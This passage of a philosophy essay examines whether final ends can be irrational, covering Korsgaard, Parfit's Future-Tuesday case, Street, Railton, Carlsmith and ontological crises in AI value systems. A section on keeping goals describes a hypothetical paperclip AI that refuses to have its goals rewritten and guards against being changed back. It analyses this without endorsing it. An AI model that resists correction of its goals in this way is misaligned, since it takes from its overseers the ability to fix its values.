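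She failed only if riding the roller coaster still had some authority over her when she no longer felt like doing it. Korsgaard concludes that the means-end principle can't be the only requirement of practical reason, because we are required to take the means to our ends only if there are also some ends we are required to have.

A Humean can accept most of this and resist the last step. The ride might have authority for the woman because she cares more about conquering her fear than about avoiding ten minutes of terror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest intrinsic desire is for health but who lights a cigarette out of habit. If people ought to do what best satisfies their strongest intrinsic desires, he ought not to smoke. He can fail to meet this standard even though it doesn't require anyone to want health. The Humean does need the claim that people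 ought to satisfy their strongest intrinsic desires, because without it there would be no reasons for ends that could carry over to the means. Korsgaard can still ask where strong desires get their authority, but the Humean can ask the same about required ends.

Finlay gives a more radical reply. He denies that there is a genuine requirement to take the means to our ends, though he agrees that if there were one, there might have to be other requirements of reason too. He argues that intending an end is intending to do what will bring it about. If you believe that only one action will bring it about, intending the end already includes intending that action. On this view, the woman who walks away no longer intends to take the ride. A smoker who lights up after resolving never to smoke again has dropped his resolution, though he may still wish he could keep it.

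An example from Broome seems to count against this. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Finlay would have to say that the man no longer intends to live, which is plausible given how he behaves. Finlay's view is less convincing about smaller lapses. A student may fully intend to finish her essay on time and know that this requires starting tonight, yet watch television all evening. She may have quietly given up or persuaded herself that tomorrow will do, but it is hard to be sure that one of these is true in every such case.

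Even if Korsgaard is right, Clippy would not be a worse planner. At most, nothing would require it to buy wire, but it would still buy it because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he thinks an agent could be very intelligent in this sense while lacking some further kind of rationality. He thinks this could be true even of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

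### Reasoning about ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962). According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai and Bernard Williams both held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Working out what causes what is reasoning about facts, and on their view it isn't practical merely because someone will use the answer. Clippy, as Yudkowsky describes it, reasons only in this factual way, working out which action would lead to the most paperclips without ever considering what is worth making.

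David Wiggins described how people reason about ends in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975). Someone who wants an interesting holiday can often easily find out how to get to places, but she has to decide what would count as interesting. She considers a week of museums, realizes that the idea tires her, and decides that she wants to walk somewhere she has never been. Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), arguing that we can make a vague end more specific and then judge the result by how well it fits with our other ends. A doctor who values both honesty and kindness might decide that honesty means never lying to patients, but doesn't require telling them a prognosis they have asked not to hear.

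This woman is working out what her end is. A Humean might call this means-end reasoning, since philosophers often count the parts of a thing as means to it, as playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata. But the score already determines which measures belong to the sonata, while nothing has yet determined what an interesting holiday is for her. Even Clippy might have to work out its end if it wondered whether a clip too small to hold paper is a paperclip, because counting paperclips wouldn't answer that question.

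Reasoning can make a vague end specific as well as find means to it, but it still starts from what the person already cares about. Two people who start with the same vague end may specify it differently without either being incoherent. This kind of reasoning therefore helps explain how someone could be wrong about what she wants, but it doesn't show that there are ends everyone has reason to adopt.

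In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz explained how someone can have a reason to acquire a new final goal. Suppose a bored retired man notices that his friends with hobbies are happier and takes up birdwatching. It won't cheer him up much unless he comes to care about the birds themselves. If he does, seeing a rare warbler becomes one of his final goals, though he had an instrumental reason for acquiring that goal. Schmidtz called the aim of acquiring other ends a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery.

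The man's reason is a reason to have the goal, and it may have little to do with whether the goal is worth achieving. If joining a fanatical sect would cheer him up just as much, he would have the same kind of reason to care about its cause.

### Keeping a goal

An agent usually has a strong reason not to replace its final goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that if he took it he would probably murder someone. Clippy would similarly refuse to rewrite itself to care about the welfare of living beings, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

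*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the general point with an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the old goal will usually lead to more. This applies only to final goals. An agent should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it stops being useful, as the shopper did when she heard about the earthquake.

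Bostrom lists several exceptions. One is that an agent may do better if others can see that its goals have changed. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose the AI is Clippy, Alice can give it enough wire for 1,000 paperclips, and it promises to give her back enough for 100. Once Clippy has the wire, it would make more paperclips by keeping it all. Alice foresees this and gives it nothing. If Clippy could visibly change its utility function so that breaking a promise was worse for it than losing 100 paperclips, Alice would hand over the wire and Clippy would make 900 paperclips, so the change would serve its original goal.

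An agent may also have reason to change its final goals if other agents care directly about what those goals are and it wants to please or frustrate them. Or it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as to become compassionate. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part. Bostrom also mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have a child because they expect to love it for its own sake. They may want to become people who love someone in that way, or they may want the experience of being parents, which includes coming to love the child like that.

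In all of these cases, the agent uses its current goals to decide whether to change them, so its reason to keep a goal is not evidence that the goal is correct. Clippy's refusal would be evidence that making paperclips is the right goal only if Clippy were more likely to refuse when the goal was right than when it was wrong. But Clippy would refuse either way, and so would the pencil maximizer.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a paperclip-making AI that changes its goal to care partly about humanity, so that people will trust it. Later it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to change it back, and it uses a lot of computing power looking for one. It now has reason to protect the new goal, as it once did the old one. Yudkowsky points out that when an AI preserves its goal of making paperclips, this doesn't show that making paperclips is as justified as doing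 good, because the AI never considers what is justified.

Yudkowsky argues that the same argument does not protect beliefs from correction. Someone who thinks the sky is green expects that she would be mistaken if she came to think it was blue, but she still has reason to look at the sky and let her belief depend on what she sees. Clippy has no similar reason to let its goal depend on an observation, since this wouldn't lead to more paperclips. An agent whose final goal was to do whatever is right would be more like the woman, because it would want to find out if it was wrong about what is right.

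### Cups now, paperclips later

*Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, describes an agent whose final goal is to make cups, but which knows that this goal will change to making paperclips at New Year. The only action available to it is to start a paperclip factory. The poster expects believers in the orthogonality thesis to say that the agent will wait until New Year, but argues that an intelligent agent would start now because it knows what it is going to want.

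The answer depends on what the agent wants in December, which the puzzle leaves unclear.

| What the agent wants in December | What it does about the factory |
|---|---|
| As many cups as possible, whenever anyone makes them | Has no reason to start it before New Year, and a reason not to if starting it would cost any cups |
| Cups made before New Year and paperclips made afterward | Starts it early enough to have it running by New Year |
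| The satisfaction of whatever goals it has at any time | May start it now, since it already cares about satisfying its later goal |

Commenters on the post defend versions of the first two answers. One suggests treating the agent as two, a cup-lover that ceases to exist at New Year and a paperclip-lover that replaces it. The cup-lover would sacrifice the paperclip-lover's factory for more cups. Another says that the agent could have a single unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". A third points out that in December the agent neither wants paperclips nor minds them, so it has no reason to build the factory or to prevent it. The poster's answer works only if the agent already cares about satisfying its future goal, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that it does.

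One of the commenters also argues that an agent whose final goals change over time is irrational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. But their axioms are about the preferences an agent has at one time, so this agent could satisfy all four in December and again in January. The change may still make the agent lose resources. Suppose it has ten cups and 100 kilograms of wire. In December it trades all the wire for one more cup, and in January it trades all eleven cups for 50 kilograms of wire. It ends up with no cups and half its wire, though each trade served the goal it had at the time.

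People face similar choices. A woman of twenty may expect to love playing the piano at sixty, but not care now about playing or about what she will want later. Many people would say that she already has a reason to keep up her lessons. Neither the means-end principle nor the four axioms can give her that reason, so if she has it, some standard must apply to her ends as well as her means.

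## Preferences that seem irrational in themselves

Several philosophers have imagined people who are well informed and coherent but want something that seems crazy, to try to show that ends can be mistaken. The most famous is the man from the previous section who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

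The man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. If he needs an operation, he will choose a very painful one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

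Parfit makes sure that no false belief explains this choice. The man knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. His indifference is just a fact about him. Parfit then argues as follows:

1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on another day only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
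2. The fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. So the man's preference is irrational.

The first premise is part of the story. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, and he thinks a wholly irrational desire doesn't directly give anyone a reason to act. Hume would reject the third premise, because the man's preference doesn't rest on a false belief. Parfit replies that a desire can also be irrational because it provides no reason for acting, but this doesn't show that any desire is irrational in this way. A Humean who thinks all reasons for acting come from desires will say the man's preference does give him a reason to choose Tuesday.

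Parfit allows for odd preferences. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. He also defends the whim of wanting parsley on the moon, an example he takes from Thomas Nagel. Even someone who chooses the worse of two pains may want to do penance or make himself tougher, but the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has no such explanation.

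Parfit offers another example for anyone who finds the case too bizarre to judge. It is a cruder version of an attitude many people have, which is to care less about pains that are further in the future. He imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. The common bias at least varies with the delay, whereas this man's concern drops by half at an arbitrary point. In 1984 Parfit thought it was perhaps defensible to care less about a pain because it is further off. In an interview, Parfit (1995) was less tolerant, saying that delay is no reason to choose a worse ordeal, since it won't make the pain any milder when it comes.

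Parfit also describes a man who gives generously to victims of a fire less than a mile from his home but won't help people who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit considers this irrational, but he says that someone with no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational. His criticism of the man therefore doesn't apply to a complete egoist, or to Clippy, which doesn't care about anyone's pain, wherever it happens.

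Parfit also claims that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. This might apply to Clippy, since useless paperclips seem to be a good example. But a Humean will deny that anything is worth desiring independently of what someone desires, so Parfit's claim assumes much of what is in dispute. The Tuesday case is more persuasive because the man already cares about pain on the other six days, and it seems he should care about it on Tuesdays too.

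In the case of Maurice, Dreier let the agent's own concerns determine which differences between outcomes matter. The Tuesday man cares what day it is, so on Dreier's view he can treat agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday as different outcomes and rank them consistently. If his preference is still irrational, it must be because the day of the week is not worth caring about in this way.

### Grass, radios and mud

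In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, such as that the man counts grass to avoid other people. If he really does enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that a good life for him would center on counting grass. Critics, by contrast, often use him as an example of someone whose ends are mistaken.

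The grass counter's enjoyment makes this easier to accept, because even someone who sees no value in knowing how many blades there are can agree that his pleasure is worth having. Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) presents a case without the pleasure. Quinn imagines that he is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't turn the radios on as a means to anything. Quinn argues that this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one.

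A Humean can reply that this is a compulsion, and that a real desire would involve something more, such as pleasure at the thought of a room full of working radios. That seems plausible for humans, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks Clippy has reasons to make paperclips, because Clippy, like the man with the radios, need not enjoy what it does or see anything good in it. If Quinn is right, Clippy's goal explains why it buys wire but gives it no reason to do so.

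In *Intention*, Anscombe considers someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thinks a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in the mud, perhaps that it is a symbol of something or that he finds it delightful. If he rejects every suggestion of this kind, it becomes hard to understand what he means by saying he wants it. Her point is therefore about whether his desire is intelligible, and it doesn't show that the desire is mistaken. He could also answer her quite easily by saying that he likes the idea of having some mud, as Nagel's dreamer likes the idea of parsley on the moon.

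Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes a preference that is harder to treat as a whim. Gibbard imagines a woman with anorexia who would rather starve to death than have a figure that could keep her alive. Real people with the illness are often in conflict with themselves or have false beliefs about their bodies, but Gibbard stipulates that this woman is fully informed and coherent. She still seems to be making a terrible mistake.

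Gibbard, an expressivist, can agree that her choice is irrational. On his view, when we call it irrational, we express our acceptance of norms that forbid it rather than describe a fact she has missed. So the strong impression that these people are irrational doesn't settle whether there are reasons independent of anyone's attitudes, and Parfit needs a further argument to show that there are.

### The agony argument

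Parfit (2001) distinguishes two kinds of theory about practical reasons. In both, a reason is a fact that counts in favor of something. For example, if calling an ambulance might save someone's life, that fact is a reason to call one. Desire-based theories hold that all our practical reasons come from our desires or aims, while value-based theories hold that they come from facts about what is good or worth achieving.

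Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) uses agony to argue against the first kind. He imagines someone who knows that some event will cause her a period of agony, but who has no desire to avoid it, even after thinking carefully about all the facts. Avoiding the agony wouldn't help her to achieve any of her other aims either. With the steps spelled out, the argument is:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
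2. On a desire-based theory, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve some desire she has now, or would have after informed and coherent deliberation.
3. Someone could have no such desire.
4. If so, a desire-based theory implies that she has no reason to avoid the agony.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

People sometimes object to the third premise on the grounds that everyone in fact wants to avoid agony. Parfit mentions believers in Hell who tried to stop sinning only when they were ill and Hell seemed near. This isn't a very good example, since they may have cared about Hell all along but expected to have time to repent. But Parfit doesn't need a real example, because a theory of what gives people reasons should apply to possible people as well. Even if everyone does want to avoid agony, the theory would give the right answer for us only by luck.

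The third premise is consistent with the definition of agony as something that the person having it wants to stop. Parfit agrees that a sensation is agony only if the person strongly dislikes it, but she will dislike it when it comes and may have no desire about it now.

Someone who thinks reasons come from desires can try to appeal to the woman's future dislike of the agony. A hiker who has just eaten breakfast may not want a sandwich, but he has a reason to pack one if he will be hungry by noon. If the woman will have a reason to end her agony when it comes, perhaps she likewise has a reason now to prevent it. Parfit objects that she may not care about her future desires, in which case her reason to heed them doesn't come from anything she wants now. He is right, but the amended theory still bases her reason on a desire, and it avoids his conclusion. It also implies that the Tuesday man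 has a reason to choose Wednesday, and that the woman of twenty has a reason to keep up her piano lessons.

Another reply is that anyone who deliberated rationally would want to avoid agony. Parfit answers that this depends on what "rationally" means. If it means being informed and coherent, someone could deliberate rationally and still lack this desire. If it means responding to the reasons to avoid agony, those reasons must exist before the desire does, which is incompatible with a desire-based theory.

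Parfit's own view has trouble with matters of taste. If one person likes the taste of olives and another hates it, it seems clear that only the first has a reason to eat them, but on Parfit's view neither has any reason to like or dislike the taste. Parfit would say that the first person's reason comes from the pleasure, but the taste is pleasant to her only because she likes it, and liking something seems very close to desiring it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) examines attempts by Parfit and T. M. Scanlon to base reasons of taste on pleasure and pain, and concludes that there is not yet a plausible rival to basing them on desires. This doesn't show that all reasons come from desires, but it makes agony a less obvious example for Parfit, since whether a sensation is agony depends on how the person reacts to it.

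Even if the agony argument succeeds, it shows only that people have reasons to avoid their own agony, and Clippy may never feel any. To show that Clippy has a reason not to cause a stranger agony, Parfit would need to argue that the stranger's agony gives everyone reasons, including agents who could never feel agony themselves.

### Street's reply

Sharon Street, a constructivist, thinks that a person's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she calls characters like Parfit's hedonist "ideally coherent eccentrics". She argues that we should imagine such a person's psychology in detail before deciding whether he is making a mistake. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two ways of imagining him that she considers, and proposes a third.

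In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily arranges an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it. This is close to Parfit's description, in which the man cares in the normal way on Tuesdays about what is happening to him. Street points out that the man's earlier and later selves are in conflict.

We can criticize this man without claiming that Tuesday agony matters in itself. Like the agent that switched from cups to paperclips, he can waste resources by working against himself. For instance, he might pay on Monday to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then pay again on Tuesday morning to move it back. This conflict between what he wants on Monday and what he wants on Tuesday may also explain why he seems irrational to us, because we imagine him on the operating table, bitterly regretting his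 choice.

To remove the regret, Street describes another man, Indy, who remains indifferent when Tuesday comes. An odd evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle that makes him feel detached from any pain on Tuesdays. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy is calm before, during and after his operation, and never wishes he had chosen Wednesday. Street thinks he is strange but isn't making a mistake.

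Chappell agrees that Indy seems reasonable, but thinks this is because Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He prefers to have his pain when it won't make him suffer, as almost anyone would.

Chappell therefore proposes a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences are about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for another day, pain feels as bad to him as ever. Chappell imagines offering him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday. If he is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering.

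The same choice creates a dilemma for Street. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to make the Tuesday man look sane. But it doesn't show that the man in the machine is making a mistake, and Street can still deny that he is. She could point out that, by his own standards, he is upset only because he is wrong about the day. That is hard to find reassuring, because his false belief doesn't make his suffering any less intense. Street also has a separate evolutionary argument for distrusting our intuitions about value.

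### Coherent people who are unmoved

If Parfit is right, a reason can leave an informed and coherent person completely unmoved. The Tuesday man might understand Parfit's argument and book the Tuesday operation anyway. Parfit would say the man still has a reason to choose Wednesday. If the man asked what this meant, Parfit could tell him that something counts in favor of Wednesday, but Parfit thinks the concept of a reason can't be explained in other terms.

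Reasons for acting may apply even to someone who doesn't respond to them, as reasons for belief seem to. One of Parfit's examples of a fact that gives a reason is that someone's fingerprints are on a gun. Suppose a detective knows this and has no innocent explanation for it, but becomes no more suspicious. Even if his beliefs are coherent, we would still say that he had a reason to suspect the owner of the prints. A Humean will answer that the detective is likely to end up with a false belief about who fired the gun, while the Tuesday man need not end up with any false belief about the world. But the Tuesday man will end up in agony, and Parfit thinks that is bad enough to give him a reason to avoid it.

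Parfit also argues that if there are no objective normative truths, nothing matters, according to a summary of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a volume in which Street and others respond to him. Street, whose essay in the volume is titled *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters*, thinks that things matter because there are creatures to whom they matter. On this view, a person's agony can matter a great deal to her and her friends but not to someone whose values give it no weight.

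The most troubling example for Street is an ideally coherent Caligula, an imagined version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what his victims feel, and none of his other values count against torturing them. Street must say that he has no reason to stop, and it seems she must also say that he has reason to continue. Other people can have excellent reasons to stop him, but these come from their own values.

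Street tries to make this easier to accept by separating moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall, according to a reader's comment on *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist. We could then call Caligula's conduct immoral without claiming that he has an overall reason to change it. The commenter points out that Caligula would plausibly not be a good person whatever anyone's attitudes were. If so, some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, even though all truths about what people have reason to do depend on attitudes. This fits badly with Street's earlier work, which counts claims about moral right and wrong among those that can't be true independently of our attitudes. The commenter isn't sure that this conflict is ultimately a problem.

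Exapologist finds Street's view plausible for a different reason. Human beings share many of their most basic value judgments because of how they evolved, so they may also share many reasons. The real Caligula may have had attitudes that counted against his cruelty, such as affection for some of the people it hurt. If so, Street could say he had a reason to stop. But she can't say this about the coherent Caligula, who by definition has no such attitudes.

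## How an agent can be wrong about its own terminal values

If Street is right, the coherent Caligula makes no mistake in wanting other people to suffer. But most people are much less coherent, and Street can accept that they are sometimes wrong about what they value. What someone says or thinks she values for its own sake may differ from her idealized values, the ones she would have on reflection. She can make this mistake even if no values exist independently of her.

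### Bob on abortion

In Yudkowsky's example, a man named Bob says that abortion is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks Bob means roughly that his own moral standards forbid it. Richard Chappell objected that this leaves nothing to dispute if we suppose that Bob's standards do forbid abortion.

Yudkowsky replies that Bob's standards are more like a short computer program he has only partly run than a list of verdicts he can read. Someone could memorize a short program and still be badly wrong about its output. For example, twelve instructions completely describe a Turing machine (a very simple theoretical computer) with six states and two symbols, yet one such machine prints about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops.

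Bob might falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. If he opposes abortion only because he wants to protect creatures with this awareness, learning the truth would change his view of abortion, but he would still want to protect such creatures. His mistake is about means, like the shopper's before she heard about the earthquake.

An agent might also be wrong about his ends because he is confused about consciousness, and therefore about what makes something a person. Suppose he says that he values human life for its own sake from the moment it begins. If he understood consciousness better, he might no longer think that a person exists from that moment, and he would then say that something else was valuable for its own sake.

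An agent can also be wrong about its terminal values if an influence it has rejected still affects, without its noticing, how much weight it gives to its ends. Bob's parents raised him as a Christian, and he has since decided that this upbringing is not a good guide to right and wrong. But it still influences him without his noticing whenever he weighs the arguments about abortion. He thinks his conclusion comes from the standards he now accepts, but it comes from ones he has rejected. A man who had the same upbringing and still approved of its influence would not be making this mistake.

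Finally, Bob might believe that God's word determines what is right and that God has forbidden abortion. If there is no God, he is wrong about what makes anything right, and the error could affect all his moral judgments. The mistake is about means if he obeys God in order to do what is right, but about ends if he values obedience for its own sake.

Hume could accept all of this. Bob's belief that he values all human life for its own sake can be false because it is a belief about himself, even though his desires are not false. But the belief can be false only if there is some fact about what Bob would value on reflection.

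### Better-informed selves

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes a traveler named Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, and that clear liquids would make him feel better. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this and would want the actual Lonnie to drink something clear.

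Metapsychology's review of Railton's *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes a more general version. Railton asks what a person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full factual information, and complete and vivid knowledge of himself would want his ordinary self to want. He doesn't ask what the improved person would want for himself, because that could be poor advice for the ordinary one. For example, someone who knows every street in Paris has no use for a map, but he would want his ordinary self to take one.

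Lonnie wants the milk in order to feel better, so he is wrong only about means. But the test also applies to ends. The actor in the first section craved fame for its own sake, and his better-informed self would presumably want him to stop craving it. Lonnie may also gain a new end if he often drinks clear liquids on his travels and feels better each time, because he may come to like them for their own sake.

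Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account is either circular or has trouble explaining why its verdicts should have authority over a person. A person might ask why he should care what a better-informed version of himself wants. If the answer is that this version knows what is good for him, then his good can't simply consist in what that version wants. If the answer is only that this version has more information, he can reply that information doesn't give anyone the right to choose his ends.

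In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposes a general theory on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to be wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. "We" means roughly the speaker and others like him, so the theory leaves open whether Clippy is one of us.

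Smith (1989) proposed a similar theory of rightness in the same symposium. He thought a theory of rightness should partly derive from a theory of value, so he did not see himself as competing with Lewis. In *The Moral Problem*, he says that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do in your actual circumstances if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well. Deliberating well includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, which can lead someone to adopt new final goals and drop old ones.

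### Whether rational agents would converge

Smith also makes a much stronger claim, that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He argues that when one person says there is reason to give to famine relief and another says there isn't, they think they are disagreeing about a single question, and they would be wrong about this if each was only describing what his own rational self would want. So Smith thinks that any reasons there are must be the same for everyone, and that if fully rational agents would not converge on what they want, there are no reasons at all. He is hopeful that they would converge, because moral argument has often led people to agree, even about questions that once divided them.

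This evidence comes from humans, who start out with fairly similar desires, so we can infer little from it about Clippy. Clippy's preferences are as unified as preferences can be, and it is hard to think of a fact about paperclips that would change them. Smith could say that no fully rational agent would care only about paperclips, but he would then be assuming a standard for judging ends that his theory was supposed to explain. Parfit, who also expects well-informed people to converge, can avoid this problem because he already believes in such a standard.

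On theories like Lewis's, a thing is a value because it would produce a certain response in us. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for such theories, since it's unclear what to say when a thing would produce that response in only some of us. Railton has less trouble because what is good for one person can differ from what is good for another. He needs only one answer for each person, but even that may be too much to expect.

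### Two orders of reflection

Suppose Elena cares equally about relieving suffering and making music, and can devote her life to only one. To find out which matters more to her, she plans to spend a year working in a hospital and a year playing in an orchestra. Each year will make her care more about what she is doing, especially if she already cares about it a lot.

Suppose that if Elena starts a year with x% of her concern on that year's work, her concern for the other kind of work falls by x% over the year. If she spends the first year in the hospital, she starts with half her concern on medicine, so her concern for music falls by half, from 50% to 25%, and her concern for medicine rises to 75%. She then starts a year in the orchestra with a quarter of her concern on music, so her concern for medicine falls by a quarter, from 75% to about 56%.

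| Order | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, then orchestra | Medicine 50, music 50 | Medicine 75, music 25 | Medicine 56, music 44 |
| Orchestra, then hospital | Medicine 50, music 50 | Medicine 25, music 75 | Medicine 44, music 56 |

Elena starts with the same values and gets the same information on both paths, but she becomes a doctor if she takes the first and a musician if she takes the second. The doctor may say that the musician became attached to music before she knew how much people suffer, while the musician may say that the doctor was too exhausted by the hospital to appreciate the orchestra. More reflection might not help, since the gap would grow from 56–44 to about 65–35 if Elena repeated the two years in the same order.

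The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this kind of dependence on order is a serious problem for theories that define a person's values by what she would value on reflection. Stipulating that the ideal order starts with the hospital, or that we should average the two results, would be a judgment about how Elena ought to form her values, and we can't derive that judgment from the facts about hospitals and orchestras. If it were already true that medicine was better than music, we could choose the order more likely to lead her to that truth. In David Enoch's comparison, an ideal judge of the time is just someone who would get the time right. But under the theories Carlsmith criticizes, we can't choose the order this way, because Elena's reflection determines what is valuable for her.

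Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealized self must know everything, it seems that self must have read the novel, and would be glad it had. To her current self, this looks more like brainwashing. Taking in all the facts might also require a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself recommending a world full of tiny mirrored machines over a world of happy puppies, for reasons he could never understand. He isn't sure whether this being would know better than he does or would just have become an alien.

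Elena may be as undecided about procedures as she is about careers, and she could choose a bad one, so letting her choose the procedure herself doesn't solve the problem. Asking which procedure she would choose on reflection doesn't help, because we would first need to know how she should reflect. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Her approval of the procedure afterward isn't enough either, because if you brainwashed her into maximizing paperclips, she might later believe the brainwashing had shown her what matters.

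Elena can still be wrong about her values. Nearly every version of her, including the doctor and the musician, would think it a terrible waste to spend her life eating bricks. She would be wrong to think that this was what she most wanted, even if there is no answer to whether she most wants medicine or music.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing, and that our hypothetical selves are only advisors. One of his friends was upset to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self. This is reassuring, but if Bob may reject any version of himself whose conclusions he dislikes, it is less clear that he is mistaken when he disagrees with one.

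### Goals whose object does not exist

Suppose a missionary's final goal is to save souls, and there are no souls. If his utility function counted only saved souls, every action would score zero and he would have no reason to prefer one to another. Correcting a false belief usually changes only how someone pursues a goal, but correcting this one would leave the missionary without a goal he could pursue.

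de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, discusses this problem for AI. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If the agent's goal refers to things in its old model and the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and proposes a way of translating the goal.

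His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five locations. De Blanc's method gives each new location s a probability φ(o | s) of corresponding to each old location o. A computer search looks for probabilities that make the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and what its actions will do. The utility of a new location is then

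U_new(s) = Σ U(o) × φ(o | s)

where the sum is over the four old locations. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. The new middle location corresponded about equally to the two old locations between the ends. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, it would therefore now assign a utility of 1 to the second location and about 0.5 to the middle one.

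De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models. It is also designed to preserve the agent's predictions, which may not be what the missionary cares about. If he used souls to explain how people think and act, the best substitute might be their brains, but he probably wouldn't want to devote his life to saving brains.

*Ontological crisis in humans*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change. A prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with one based on particle physics. The new model has no objects labeled as coins, so the robot's utility function has nothing to apply to and the robot crashes. People mostly avoid this by keeping their everyday picture of the world and using physics only when they need it.

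LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. It describes this as a mild crisis at most, because someone who stops believing in God still believes in people and ordinary objects. But a commenter points out that it may be harder to deal with learning that something isn't real than with learning that it isn't fundamental. A robot that seeks coins could in principle learn to find them again after discovering that they are made of particles, while a missionary who loses his faith has no such option, even though his picture of the world has changed much less.

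Yudkowsky's advice, in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is to keep as much of our values as we can when we learn more about the world. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They shouldn't conclude that nothing is warm, but should value the motion of particles as they valued warmth before. For someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God, he describes three options:

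- Despair, because nothing can fill the gap.
- Look for the thing most like God and base goodness on that.
- Go back to the feelings and intuitions that came before the theory, and work out what they imply in a world without God.

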